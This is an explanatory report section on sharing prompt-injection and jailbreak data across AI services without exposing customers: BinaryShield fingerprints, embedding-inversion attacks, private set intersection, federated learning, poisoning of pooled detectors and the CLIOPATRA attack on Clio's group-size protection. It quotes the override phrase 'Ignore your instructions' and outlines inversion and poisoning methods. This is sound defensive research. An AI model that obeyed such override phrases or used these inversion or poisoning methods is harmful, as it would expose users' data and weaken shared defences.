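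## Can a malicious prompt be shared without exposing the customer's words?

Sometimes the sender can cut the customer's words out. In the GitHub theft, the attacker wrote the whole planted issue, so an analyst could send its text to other companies without revealing anything about the victim. Separating the two is harder when the attacker's instruction is buried in a customer's document. Somebody also has to read the prompt, which Salesforce doesn't allow its security team to do. Even where reading is allowed, few teams could read thousands of suspicious prompts a day.

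Software can compute a fingerprint of a prompt without anyone reading the prompt, and a recipient can compare that fingerprint with those of prompts in its own logs. A useful fingerprint has to match reworded versions of an attack while revealing little about the original text. These aims conflict, because a fingerprint must contain information about a prompt's meaning to match reworded versions.

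### Hashes, SimHash and embeddings

An exact hash fails the first requirement, because changing "Ignore your instructions" to "Disregard your instructions" produces an unrelated hash. It also doesn't always keep the original data secret, because a recipient can hash a guess and compare the two hashes. For example, there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so a computer can hash them all and identify any address from its hash.

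SimHash, a method for finding near-duplicate web pages, produces similar codes for texts with similar wording. It sets each bit of the code by a tally over all the words, so replacing one word in a hundred changes few bits, but a paraphrase that replaces most of the words changes many.

An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they share few words. Companies sometimes store or send embeddings instead of text because they believe nobody can read them.

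*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) challenged that belief with an attack called vec2text, which works by repeated correction:

1. A trained model guesses the text from its embedding.
2. The attacker computes the embedding of the guess, using the same embedding model as the victim.
3. A second trained model examines the difference between the two embeddings and revises the guess.
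4. The attacker repeats the second and third steps, up to 50 times in the main tests.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis and Langerak, 2025) repeated the attack on passages of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). The first guess was never exactly right, but after 50 rounds, with several candidates kept at each round, the attack recovered 94% of the passages word for word. On longer passages of about 81 tokens, and with a different embedding model, it recovered only 8% word for word, though it still got most of the words. It also recovered 36% of easy passwords and 4% of hard ones.

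Newer commercial embedding models have the same weakness. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) reports an attack on embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small that recovered the exact text of 47.4% of short health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones. The texts were 60 to 80 characters long, so these rates don't apply to whole documents.

Vec2text must be trained on about five million pairs of texts and embeddings for each embedding model it attacks. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) presents an algorithm that works on any embedding model without separate training for each one, and reports that over 80% of the sensitive information it looked for leaked from a collection of company emails. A company that sends plain embeddings of its customers' prompts should therefore assume that a determined recipient can read much of them.

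### How BinaryShield works

Microsoft's Isak and Gill (2026), in *Developing & Deploying AI Fingerprints for Advanced Threat Detection*, presented BinaryShield, which removes most of the detail from an embedding before anyone shares it. When one service flags a suspicious prompt, the system does the following:

1. It removes personal data, such as names and email addresses, from the prompt.
2. It computes an embedding of the remaining text, which had 768 numbers in the first set of tests.
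3. It keeps only the sign of each number, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The numbers 0.12, −0.40, 0.03 and −0.07 become 1010.
4. It flips some of the bits at random.
5. It sends the result to the company's other services. Each counts how many bits differ from the fingerprints of its own past prompts, a measure called the Hamming distance, and treats any distance up to a set threshold as a match. Only the number of matches goes back to the sender.

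The random flipping in step 4 is called randomised response. Social scientists have used it since the 1960s to ask embarrassing questions. Each person sometimes gives a false answer at random, so no single answer proves anything, but the researcher knows the rate of false answers and can correct the totals. BinaryShield keeps each bit with probability

*p* = *e*^α / (*e*^α + 1)

and flips it otherwise. The number α is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more noise. At α = 2, *p* is 0.881, so about 92 of the 768 bits flip. Two noisy copies of the same original differ wherever exactly one of them has flipped, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 0.21. They therefore differ in about 161 bits. Two completely random fingerprints differ in about 384.

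A reworded attack falls somewhere in between. If two fingerprints differ in *h* bits before the noise, then at α = 2 they differ afterwards in about

161 + 0.58*h*

bits. Suppose a paraphrase differs from the original in 150 bits. The noise raises that distance to about 248 and leaves the distance between unrelated fingerprints at 384. The gap that separates the paraphrase from unrelated prompts shrinks from 234 bits to 136. At α = 1 it would be only about 50, and chance alone often moves a distance by 14 bits or more.

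| Privacy budget α | Chance that a bit flips | Bits flipped in one fingerprint | Bits that differ between two noisy copies | F1 on paraphrased attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 43.8% | 336 | 378 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 207 | 302 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 92 | 161 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 36 | 69 | 0.95 |

The published design adds noise to both the fingerprint being shared and the fingerprints in the receiving service's own log. A service could match more accurately by leaving the noise out of its log, since those fingerprints never leave the service. Two copies of a prompt would then differ in 92 bits instead of 161, without reducing the sender's privacy. However, anyone who stole the log would get fingerprints without noise.

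### How well the fingerprints match

The first tests started from real jailbreak prompts. GPT-4o made variants of each one by replacing one to 20 words with synonyms or by paraphrasing the whole prompt. The tests paired each attack with its variant, and each harmless prompt with an unrelated harmless prompt. The fingerprints had to show which pairs were related.

BinaryShield and SimHash both scored almost perfectly when up to ten words changed. With 20 changed words, BinaryShield had an F1 score of 0.99 and SimHash 0.96. On full paraphrases, the scores were 0.94 and 0.77, so the embedding helps when an attacker changes most of the wording.

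However, half of the pairs in this test were attacks, and the base-rate problem that Axelsson described also applies to matching. BinaryShield's precision on paraphrases was 0.92 and its recall 0.95, so it wrongly matched about 8% of the unrelated pairs. At that rate, comparing one fingerprint with 100,000 harmless logged prompts would produce about 8,000 false matches. A stricter threshold would reduce them but miss more paraphrases.

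A second test is closer to searching a real log. The researchers hid paraphrased attacks among as many as 100,000 entries, nearly all of them real conversations with chatbots, and used the original attacks as queries. At α = 2, BinaryShield ranked the right paraphrase first for 79.2% of queries, compared with 85.3% for plain embeddings, and in the top five for 92.9%, compared with 96.5%. Making the log ten times larger reduced BinaryShield's first figure by only 1.9 percentage points.

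Adding more noise made matching less accurate. At α = 1, with 50,000 entries, the correct paraphrase ranked first for only 44% of queries, and at α = 0.1 it never ranked first.

In the search test, the log always contained the paraphrase, but most real logs will contain no version of a new attack. Searching those logs still returns the closest entry, so the recipient needs a threshold to decide whether it is a match, which brings back the problem of false matches. The test also used a larger embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Its storage figures work out to 3,072 bits (384 bytes) per fingerprint, so a 768-bit fingerprint might do worse.

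Short codes do make searching much faster. Comparing 968 attacks with 100,000 entries took 0.38 seconds, against 14.5 seconds for plain embeddings.

The synthetic variants are an imperfect substitute for real attacks. In a check on 500 prompts, a Microsoft filter flagged 80.4% of the originals and 78.0% of the paraphrases. This suggests the paraphrases still look like attacks, but doesn't show that they would still work on a model. The GPT-4o paraphrases also weren't designed to avoid a match, as an attacker's would be if the attacker knew about the fingerprints. All the prompts were in English, and the researchers chose the thresholds using their own test data.

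Jailbreaks are also an easy case because the attack usually makes up most of the prompt. In an injection against an agent, the attacker's instruction may be one sentence in a ten-page document, and the embedding will mostly reflect the rest of the document. The same sentence hidden in a loan application and in a CV could therefore produce very different fingerprints. Fingerprinting only the suspicious passage would help if the detector can find where it begins and ends.

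### What the privacy budget guarantees

BinaryShield's privacy claim rests on differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn from a released result. In the form that applies here, a method has budget ε if, for any two possible inputs *x* and *x*′ and any output *y*,

P(*y* given *x*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*y* given *x*′)

If ε is small, every output is nearly as likely to come from one text as from the other, so a recipient can't tell which text produced it. BinaryShield meets this condition for each bit with ε = α. At α = 2, a particular bit value can be at most *e*² (about 7.4) times as likely under one text as under the other.

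But a recipient gets all 768 bits, and the budgets for each bit add up. If two originals differ in every bit, the limit for the whole fingerprint is *e*^(768 × 2) = *e*^1,536, a 668-digit number so large that the limit rules out almost nothing.

Most pairs of prompts differ in only some bits, but the limit grows quickly even for similar prompts. It is about 55 if their fingerprints differ in two bits and 485 million if they differ in ten. The guarantee can therefore hide a detail that barely changes the fingerprint, but not the subject of the prompt. Giving the whole 768-bit fingerprint a budget of 2 would require an α of 0.0026. Each bit would then flip 49.9% of the time, making the fingerprint useless for matching.

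A recipient who suspects which text a fingerprint came from can easily check. Suppose an employee at one service has a copy of a confidential memo and wonders whether a customer of another service pasted it into a prompt. The employee computes the memo's fingerprint without noise and compares it with the one received. About 92 bits will differ, give or take 9, if the memo was the source, and usually hundreds if the text was unrelated. Adding enough noise to prevent this check would also prevent services from recognising attacks, since both depend on the same comparison.

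The protection weakens further if a service sends the same prompt repeatedly with fresh noise each time. A recipient with five copies can take the majority value of each bit, which reduces the expected number of wrong bits from 92 to about 11. A service can avoid this by storing the first noisy fingerprint of each text and resending it.

The match counts can leak information too. A service could send out the fingerprint of a harmless document, and a reply of one match instead of none would suggest that another service had processed that document.

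### Could a recipient rebuild the prompt?

Recovering an unknown text is harder than confirming a guess, but the BinaryShield paper doesn't test whether anyone could do it. The paper relies on the noise and on the process being hard to reverse, and treats resistance to reconstruction as a separate question. It also argues that the fingerprints keep some privacy at high values of α because some bits still flip. But a few wrong bits don't prevent a recipient from recovering the rest of the meaning.

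Discarding detail does make reconstruction harder. Seputis and Langerak rounded each number in an embedding to one of 256 levels and measured how closely vec2text's output matched the original wording, on a scale from 0 to 100. On one dataset the score fell from 59 to 19, with no loss in search quality, but on another it fell only from 36 to 27. BinaryShield discards more detail, keeping two levels instead of 256. However, Seputis and Langerak used vec2text unchanged, and an attacker who adapted it to the rounding might recover more.

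Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, showed how much attackers can gain by adapting to another common protection, which adds a small amount of random noise to each number in an embedding. Noise disrupts vec2text because the attacker compares a noisy target with a noisy embedding of the guess, and the two sets of noise add up. Wang and colleagues trained a network to remove noise, using only noisy examples, then applied it to both the target and the guess's embedding.

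This raised the wording score from 19 to 49 on one embedding model. On a collection of toxic prompts, the score rose from 21 to 72, close to the 81 that vec2text reached without noise. Prompts that a security system has flagged may resemble that collection more than they resemble ordinary text.

The attack doesn't transfer directly to BinaryShield, which distorts embeddings much more. The noisy embeddings in that experiment scored 0.92 against the originals, on a scale where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. If the numbers in an embedding roughly follow a bell curve, a BinaryShield fingerprint at α = 2 would score about 0.61. That much distortion may hide the exact wording, but it might not hide the topic, the type of customer or an unusual request.

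An insider at a service that takes part in BinaryShield would be well placed to test whether fingerprints can be turned back into words. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compared reconstruction attacks and found that all of them need either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Every participating service has access to the model, because they must all use the same one to make comparable fingerprints. An employee could run millions of public texts through the process and train a model to reconstruct the words from the resulting bits.

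The designers could run the same experiment and report how often it recovers names, topics and whole sentences. Until someone does, it seems sensible to restrict who can read the fingerprints. Elaasar and Lopes recommend access controls on stored embeddings for the same reason.

Removing personal data before creating the embedding is probably the most dependable protection, since nobody can recover a name that was never in it. But software makes mistakes at this step too. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) tested three language models on threat reports containing 92 inserted details about people and organisations. Each model missed at most three details when prompted to protect the victim's privacy, but they also removed useful information. They leaked details when prompted to keep the report useful.

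Some details are both private and useful. An internal network address can identify the victim and also help others understand the attack. If an injected instruction is to send files to a particular email address, that address is the best indicator in the prompt, but a tool that removes all email addresses would delete it. Before making the fingerprint, a service could extract such indicators and share them separately.

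### One company's services, not rival firms

BinaryShield is designed for an organisation that runs several AI services and whose privacy rules prevent those services from seeing one another's prompts. In a variation, a cloud provider compares attacks on two customers that must keep their data separate. In both cases, a single operator controls the process. The attacker in the threat model is an outsider who sends prompts and can't read the fingerprints, so the model doesn't cover a recipient who wants to learn about the sender's customers.

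Rival firms would have that motive. They would also have to agree on one embedding model, because fingerprints from different models can't be compared. If the model ran on an outside company's servers, each firm would have to send that company the text to fingerprint it. If the firms later changed models, they would need the original prompts to recompute their old fingerprints, but they may have deleted those prompts after 30 days.

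Within one company, that same deletion is a reason to use fingerprints. A service could keep them after deleting the prompts and still check whether it had received an attack that was reported 45 days late. Whether it may legally keep them depends partly on whether anyone can link a fingerprint back to a person.

There is little evidence that BinaryShield is in real use. A headline by Thomson (2026), *Microsoft is ‘fingerprinting’ LLM attacks using BinaryShield*, suggests that the company uses the system, but the published summary of Isak and Gill's talk gives no figures for services connected, fingerprints sent or attacks caught. There also seems to be no published attack on BinaryShield itself, perhaps only because nobody has tried. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still listed privacy-preserving incident sharing as one of the projects that researchers should take on.

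### Private set intersection

Companies that only need to know which indicators they have in common can use private set intersection, a family of cryptographic methods that let parties find the items on more than one list without revealing the rest.

In *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection*, Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum (2025) applied private set intersection to detecting attacks on Canadian universities and research institutions. An outside address that connects to at least three institutions within an hour is often an attacker's. The institutions already look for such addresses by sending their full connection logs to CANARIE, their shared network provider, so CANARIE can read far more than it needs. The new method finds the same addresses without giving CANARIE the logs.

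It relies on the fact that three points determine a quadratic curve, while two don't. The institutions share a secret key, and use it to turn each address into a curve of the form

*y* = *ax* + *bx*²

which always passes through zero at *x* = 0. Institution 1 sends the curve's height at *x* = 1, institution 2 its height at *x* = 2, and so on. For any three heights from institutions 1, 2 and 3, a central computer can calculate where the curve through them crosses *x* = 0:

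3*y*₁ − 3*y*₂ + *y*₃

If all three have an address whose curve is 4*x* + *x*², they send 5, 12 and 21, and the result is 15 − 36 + 21 = 0. The zero shows that these institutions share an address. The computer cannot identify the address, but it sends each institution a list of which of its entries matched. If the third had a different address and sent 30, the result would be 9, which would reveal nothing useful. The real method uses enormous numbers, so a zero almost never occurs by accident.

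Nothing marks which of the many thousands of heights belong together, so the computer has a very large number of combinations to try. Arpaci and colleagues reduce this number by sorting the heights into numbered bins, so that matching ones are likely to fall in bins with the same number. They tested the method on a week of real logs from 54 institutions. An average of 33 took part each hour, and the largest list averaged about 144,000 addresses. Finding the matches took 170 seconds on average and 438 at most, on a server with 80 processor cores. The best earlier method would have needed days. Each institution also needs time to prepare its list.

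The privacy guarantee holds only if everyone follows the procedure. The faster version also requires that no institution give the central computer the secret key, because the computer could then test every possible address. A slower version removes that risk by dividing the secrets among several parties. In either version, an institution can add an address to its own list to find out whether others have it, though with a threshold of three it would get an answer only if at least two others do.

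This method suits stolen credentials, file hashes, account names and addresses, which match exactly or not at all. Reworded prompts need a version that finds near matches. *Distance-Aware Private Set Intersection* (2021) offers one based on Hamming distance, the measure BinaryShield also uses to compare fingerprints. In principle, two rival firms could use such a method to learn only which of their fingerprints are close, without exchanging them all.

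The amount of work required for prompts is unknown. Many recent methods measure distance between short lists of numbers, and *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) tested lists of only four to 16 numbers. *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (2026) explains that one common technique multiplies the work by 2^*d* for lists of *d* numbers. That factor is 65,536 for 16 numbers and impractically large for 768. Methods for Hamming distance avoid this problem, but BinaryShield needs a very loose match. One of its thresholds accepted fingerprints that differed in 276 of 768 bits, so a method designed for nearly identical codes might not work.

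### Secure aggregation and federated learning

Companies may want a total rather than a list of matches. Secure aggregation lets them add up private numbers without revealing any single one. Suppose companies A, B and C find 4, 0 and 7 matches for a fingerprint. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts:

| Company | Matches | With B or A | With C | Number it sends |
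|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +50 | +20 | 74 |
| B | 0 | −50 | +35 | −15 |
| C | 7 | −20 (with A) | −35 (with B) | −48 |

The random numbers cancel, and the three messages add up to 11. Real systems use much larger random numbers, so each message alone looks meaningless. In BinaryShield, this could hide which service reported a match. But A and B could together work out C's count by subtracting their own counts from the total, and a total of zero reveals that every count is zero.

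The arithmetic takes little compute. Most of the overhead comes from coordination, because every pair of companies needs a shared secret, and 100 companies form 4,950 pairs. If one company drops out halfway, its random numbers no longer cancel, and the others need a way to reconstruct them. No one appears to have published measurements of secure aggregation for attacks on AI systems.

Federated learning lets companies train a shared detector without pooling their prompts. Each company trains a copy on its own data and sends the resulting changes in the model's internal numbers to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the changes, usually giving more weight to companies with more data, and sends out the updated model for another round.

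*Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning* (2025) tested federated training with three simulated participants. The shared detector and one trained on the pooled data both classified all 102 test prompts correctly, half of which were malicious. But the test was too small and too easy to show that federated training doesn't reduce accuracy. Even with no errors on the 51 harmless prompts, the actual false positive rate could be almost 6%.

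Even if each company keeps its prompts on its own systems, the changes it sends to the shared model may reveal them. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* cites several studies that reconstructed training data from the signals a model produces during training. Secure aggregation can hide each company's changes from the coordinator, but it also makes a malicious contribution harder to spot. The finished detector may also retain some of the text it was trained on, and every company receives a copy.

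| Method | What it can share | What it hides, and from whom | Main cost or weakness | Measured security test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryShield | Similar prompts | Exact text, from other services, to an unknown degree | No test of reconstruction | 79.2% top-one matches among 100,000 entries |
| Private set intersection | Identical indicators | Non-matching items, from the other members and the central computer | Heavy computation; members can test guesses | 33 institutions, 170 seconds |
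| Secure aggregation | Totals | Each member's number, from the coordinator | Coordination; small groups reveal more | None found for attacks on AI systems |
| Federated learning | A trained detector | Original prompts, from the coordinator and other members | Repeated training; changes to the model can leak data | 102 prompts, no errors |

Rival companies may find it most practical to share a text attack by writing a new example of it. A model could put the same kind of instruction in a document about an invented customer, and an analyst could check that it contains nothing from the real customer before sending it as plain text. The recipient would not need the same embedding model as the sender, and could train filters on its own variants of the example, as Peng and colleagues did with a single observed jailbreak. The new example would be less useful for finding past victims, because it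 resembles the attack's method more than its wording. It would also need testing, since a filter trained on an example that no longer works on a model could learn the wrong pattern.

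## What can go wrong when many customers' security data are pooled?

A company that receives a newly written example of an attack can test it before relying on it, but pooling often skips this step. A platform or security vendor combines records from many customers, or models trained on those records, into one detector that it runs for all of them. The customers may have little in common, some of what they contribute may be false, and the detector's mistakes reach every customer.

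### Customers who are not alike

Suppose agents at firm A read 10 ± 2 records a session, and agents at firm B, which processes data in bulk, read 1,000 ± 200. If a platform pools equal numbers of sessions from both, the mean is 505 and the standard deviation is

√((2² + 200²) / 2 + 495²) ≈ 515

where 495 is the distance from each firm's mean to the pooled mean. A session at A that reads 300 records is 145 standard deviations above A's norm, but below the pooled mean. The table assumes an alarm at three standard deviations above the mean.

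| Baseline | Records at which the alarm sounds | Theft of 300 records at A | Ordinary session of 1,000 records at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own | 16 at A, 1,600 at B | Alarm | No alarm |
| A and B pooled equally | About 2,050 | Missed | No alarm |
| 99 firms like A and one like B | About 320 | Missed | False alarm |

Adding more firms like A doesn't solve the problem. Even in a pool of 100 firms, B's few sessions inflate the standard deviation enough to hide the theft at A, while nearly every session at B sets off the alarm.

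Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, trained two anomaly detectors on security alerts from an Indonesian telecoms operator, then ran them unchanged on 237,783 events from a government health agency. The AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.47 for one detector and from 0.77 to 0.47 for the other, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Of the events that the detectors ranked highest, 61% and 63% were real threats, whereas 66% would have been if events were chosen at random.

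The cause was partly different behaviour and partly that the agency used another monitoring product, some of whose fields had no equivalent at the operator. One input held an event's direction in the operator's data but its credibility in the agency's, and the agency's export had no login field. Tenants of a single platform avoid some of this because they share a log format, but a vendor that collects logs from many products will face both problems.

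The simplest remedy is to share the software and let each customer learn its own baseline, but each customer's detector then learns only from what has happened to that customer. *Hierarchical Personalized Federated Learning for Fine-Grained Intrusion Detection* (2026) measured this on network traffic. In one test, locally trained models had an F1 score of 0.991 on their own traffic and 0.953 on other participants'. Averaging everyone's models into one gave 0.967 and 0.980. Sharing some layers of the model and keeping others local gave 0.990 and 0.965. This compromise kept nearly all of the local models' advantage on their own traffic and closed a little under half of the gap between the local and averaged models on other participants' traffic.

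Sharing can matter much more to a customer that nobody has attacked yet. In *Federated Intrusion Detection System Based on Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2025), one participant had only normal traffic but could detect attacks after learning from the others.

A firm can also compare itself with a peer group of similar firms, which helps if an attacker was active before its own baseline began. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) suggests a formula for comparing users that would work for firms too:

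*z* = (*x* − median of the group) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance from the group's median, and the factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. Suppose the agents at five similar firms read an average of 8, 9, 10, 12 and 40 records a session. The median is 10 and the MAD is 2, so the last firm scores about 10. An average of 40 records would be normal by that firm's own baseline, and the high score may just mean that the firm gives its agents bigger jobs.

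The third remedy is to share detection rules while each firm keeps its norms private. For example, a rule might trigger an alert when the number of records an agent reads is more than five standard deviations above that agent's mean. The threshold works out to 20 records at A and 2,000 at B, so both firms can use the same rule without revealing their figures. *PROTEAN* (2025) does something similar with learned detectors, whose owners share prototypes, which are summaries of what each type of attack looks like. With ten very different participants, it did 6% to 66% better on one dataset than the methods it was compared against.

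### False reports and mislabelled data

A dishonest contributor to a pool can affect every customer in it, whereas an attacker who contaminates a single customer's baseline affects only that customer. The contributor can label attacks as harmless so that the shared detector lets them through, or report a rival's address as malicious so that other members block it.

Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, simulated the first kind of sabotage. Three participants each trained 100 decision trees on network traffic, and the shared detector took a majority vote of all 300. When one participant reversed 60% of its labels, the shared detector was still right 99.96% of the time, because the 200 trees from the other two participants outvoted the saboteur's 100. The accuracy of the saboteur's trees on a common test set fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, which would have revealed the sabotage to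 a coordinator who tested each contribution.

This is an easy case because the saboteur was outnumbered two to one and reversed labels at random. Someone who mislabelled only one rare kind of attack might hardly change the overall accuracy, so a coordinator should test accuracy on each kind separately. Muallem and colleagues expect sabotage to harm a detector that averages its members' models more than one that counts their votes.

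Trusting contributors' claims about their own data can be much worse. *FedPot* (2024) pooled data from honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract attackers. One version gave more influence to members who claimed to have high-quality data, and its accuracy fell to 46% when some of them lied. A version that didn't rely on these claims stayed accurate.

**Robust aggregation** limits how far any one contributor can move the result. A coordinator can combine contributions with a median, which resists extreme values, or with a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Other methods discard whole contributions that lie far from the rest. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) notes that newer attacks are designed to evade such defences, for example by making only small changes.

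These methods can also wrongly flag an unusual customer as dishonest. If firm B joined a pool of firms like A, its honest contribution would differ most from the others. *PoCQ* (2026) finds the same weakness in reputation systems, which base trust in members on their past contributions, and argues against expelling anyone permanently on statistical evidence alone.

*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) measured how often defences miss malicious contributors and how often they flag honest ones. A distance-based filter caught about 99% of malicious contributors in a simple setting, but in a harder test on road-sign images it also flagged about 26% of the honest ones. An existing reputation scheme caught as few as 18% of malicious contributors under some attacks, which then succeeded almost every time.

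It's hard to say how often anyone poisons a real pool, because companies rarely disclose confirmed cases, according to *False Alarms, Real Damage* (2025). The best-known dispute concerns antivirus companies, which compare verdicts on suspicious files through a site called VirusTotal. In 2010, Kaspersky submitted 20 harmless files as an experiment, and 14 other antivirus engines copied its false verdicts, according to Softpedia's *Kaspersky Lab Accused of Creating Fake Malware to Discredit Competitors*. In 2015, Reuters reported allegations that Kaspersky had secretly tricked competitors into flagging clean files. Kaspersky denied this and said that an unknown party had manipulated it in November 2012 into classifying files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the Steam gaming platform as malicious.

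The experiment shows that counting verdicts can mislead. If 15 companies flag a file but 14 of them copied the first, only one company judged the file independently. A pool should therefore record where each report originally came from. Help Net Security's *Your threat feed is someone else’s database* calls this record the "undo button", since a company that discovers a bad source needs to find everything that source added.

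The most useful defence for an ordinary member is probably to test each shared rule on the member's own past sessions before letting it block anything. If someone has falsely reported a supplier's address as malicious, a firm that contacts that supplier every day will notice at once. A firm that has never dealt with the supplier will find no matches and may switch the rule on, which does little harm until the firm becomes a customer of that supplier.

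### When every customer gets the same mistake

Shared verdicts can be wrong even when nobody has sabotaged them. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Indicator of Benignity*, studied a security vendor whose list of malicious domains feeds the firewalls of more than 65,000 organisations. The list grows by about 1.6 million domains a day. From 2019 to 2024, the vendor accepted 121,073 complaints that it had blocked a harmless domain, though some sites had been compromised earlier and then cleaned up.

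That is a tiny share of the list, but users report only the errors they notice. Half of the complaints came more than 120 days after the vendor had listed the domain. When the researchers searched two months of new listings for evidence that domains were harmless, they found another 4,338 errors, more than customers would normally report in that time. For 97.7% of the wrongly blocked domains, only one user ever complained. A vendor that waited for a second complaint before investigating would leave nearly all of these errors in place.

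Mistakes can also spread between vendors. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, sent harmless but suspicious-looking programs to 30 security vendors and traced what happened to the web addresses inside them. Only 17% of the vendors shared what they extracted. Many vendors depended on four others that acted as hubs, enriching and redistributing the information. An error or outage at one hub could affect companies that have never bought anything from it.

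The worst failure of shared detection content so far happened on 19 July 2024. The security company CrowdStrike sent an update to its customers' Windows machines at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, by which time it had crashed about 8.5 million of them. The update was meant to gather telemetry on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

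CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had been present since February:

1. A new type of rule could check 21 pieces of information, but the software on the machines supplied only 20.
2. In tests, and in the first rules of this type, the 21st check accepted any value, so the software never had to look for the missing piece.
3. One of the two rules released on 19 July required a particular value there.
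4. The program that checked rules before release also assumed that there were 21 pieces, so it approved the rule.
5. Each machine tried to read the missing piece from memory that wasn't part of the list, and Windows crashed.

Customers could already delay new versions of the CrowdStrike software, but they couldn't delay these rules, which the company treated as data and delivered to everyone. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* adds that rule updates hadn't gone through the same internal tests as software.

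After the crash, CrowdStrike fixed the mismatch and began testing every new rule instead of relying on tests of the first rule of each type. New rules now go to a small group of machines first and then to larger groups, with a pause after each step to check for crashes or a surge in false alarms. Customers can choose when and where to install them. The company also hired two outside firms to review its code.

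A wrong rule about AI agents could stop every customer's agents within the same minute if the platform ends suspicious sessions automatically, as Salesforce plans to do. SafePrompt's *Network Intelligence* describes a service that already applies blocking rules across customers. A nightly job looks for patterns in recently flagged prompts, and the service then blocks matching prompts for all customers. The description mentions no human review or trial period before the blocking starts.

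Releasing a rule in stages easily catches a crash but can miss errors that affect only a few customers. Suppose a rule wrongly blocks legitimate work at one customer in 500, and the platform tries it on 50 customers first. The chance that none of the 50 is affected is (499/500)⁵⁰, or about 90%. In that case, the rule would go to all 5,000 customers and disrupt about ten of them.

Staging also delays protection against an attack that is already spreading. A platform could reduce this delay by sending the rule to everyone in a mode that only records matches, then turning on blocking in stages. However, CrowdStrike's update was only meant to collect telemetry, so even a rule that blocks nothing needs testing for crashes.

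The opposite mistake, a rule that wrongly treats an attack as harmless, might go unnoticed for months. Suppose ten firms each have a 20% chance of missing a new attack. If their detectors fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million, and a firm that catches it can warn the others. If they all run the same detector, the chance is 20%. On average, two firms miss the attack in either case, but when a shared detector misses it, no firm can warn the others.

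Real detectors are never fully independent, but different kinds can complement one another. At the telecoms operator, Ghifiardi and Rachman gave two detectors the same seven inputs and compared the 32 groups of alerts that each ranked highest. The two lists had no groups in common, yet at least 95% of the alerts in each list were real threats. About half of all the alerts in the test were real, so the task was easier than finding rare attacks. The result still suggests that customers of a shared detector should keep a second one that works differently.

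### What metadata can give away

A pool can expose its members even if it holds none of their text. Albakri, Boiten and De Lemos (2018), in *Risks of Sharing Cyber Incident Information*, examined 123 fields in a standard incident-reporting format. Some fields identify the organisation directly, and others do so only in combination. The fields can also reveal which systems an attack affected and where the organisation's defences are weak. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) points out that an attacker who obtained such information could use it against other organisations that have been slower to install fixes.

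Removing a victim's name from an incident report doesn't always hide its identity. CIDAWG, a US working group that planned an anonymous collection of incident reports, wanted to record each contributor's industry, size and reporting dates. Suppose a pool of 2,000 firms includes 40 hospital groups, six of which have more than 10,000 staff, and only one of those six uses a particular connector between its agents and its patient records. From a report that includes the industry, size and connector, anyone who knows the sector could work out which firm was attacked and what software it runs.

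An attack pattern can also identify a customer. Bassill, who founded a company that sells a shared security service, gives the example of unusual lookups of a particular subdomain. The service therefore shares a pattern only after several customers have seen it, and adds a delay so that nobody can infer from the timing where the pattern first appeared.

There is some evidence that minimum group sizes help. *CanaryBench* (2026) planted made-up secrets in 3,000 synthetic conversations, then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group. When the summaries drew on example text, secrets leaked from 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Requiring at least 25 conversations per group and automatically removing recognisable personal details stopped all the leaks. Nobody in the experiment tried to defeat these protections.

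An attacker who can add records can get around the minimum group size. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) demonstrated this on Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising how people use Claude. Clio groups similar conversations, discards small groups and has a model check the summaries for private details. The attacker adds enough similar conversations to bring a group up to the minimum, so that the target is the only real person in it. In tests with invented medical conversations, this revealed patients' illnesses more often than informed guessing did, and the model that checked for leaks was unreliable.

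In *Research highlight*, a privacy researcher who writes as Ted says experts have known for decades that group sizes give weak protection against active attackers. Ted also stresses that the attack was tested in a laboratory and involved no real users. Differential privacy did better against the same attack, even with a fairly large privacy budget.

On a security platform, an attacker might open several customer accounts to get a pattern past the minimum number of customers. The attacker could spread a false report the same way, so it makes sense to count only established customers who are independent of one another. A minimum group size, however large, also fails to protect customers when everyone in the group has the same secret. For example, a notice that all eight shipping companies in a pool suffered an attack reveals that each of them was attacked.

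A higher threshold also delays warnings. If an attack reaches a new tenant every six hours and the platform waits for five victims, the platform sends no warning for the first 24 hours. An attack aimed at only three tenants would never trigger one. Bassill considers this trade-off unavoidable and recommends different thresholds for different indicators. The hash of a stolen file might need no threshold if it reveals nothing about the file's owner, while a detailed sequence of tool calls might need a high one.

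### Do shared rules help attackers?

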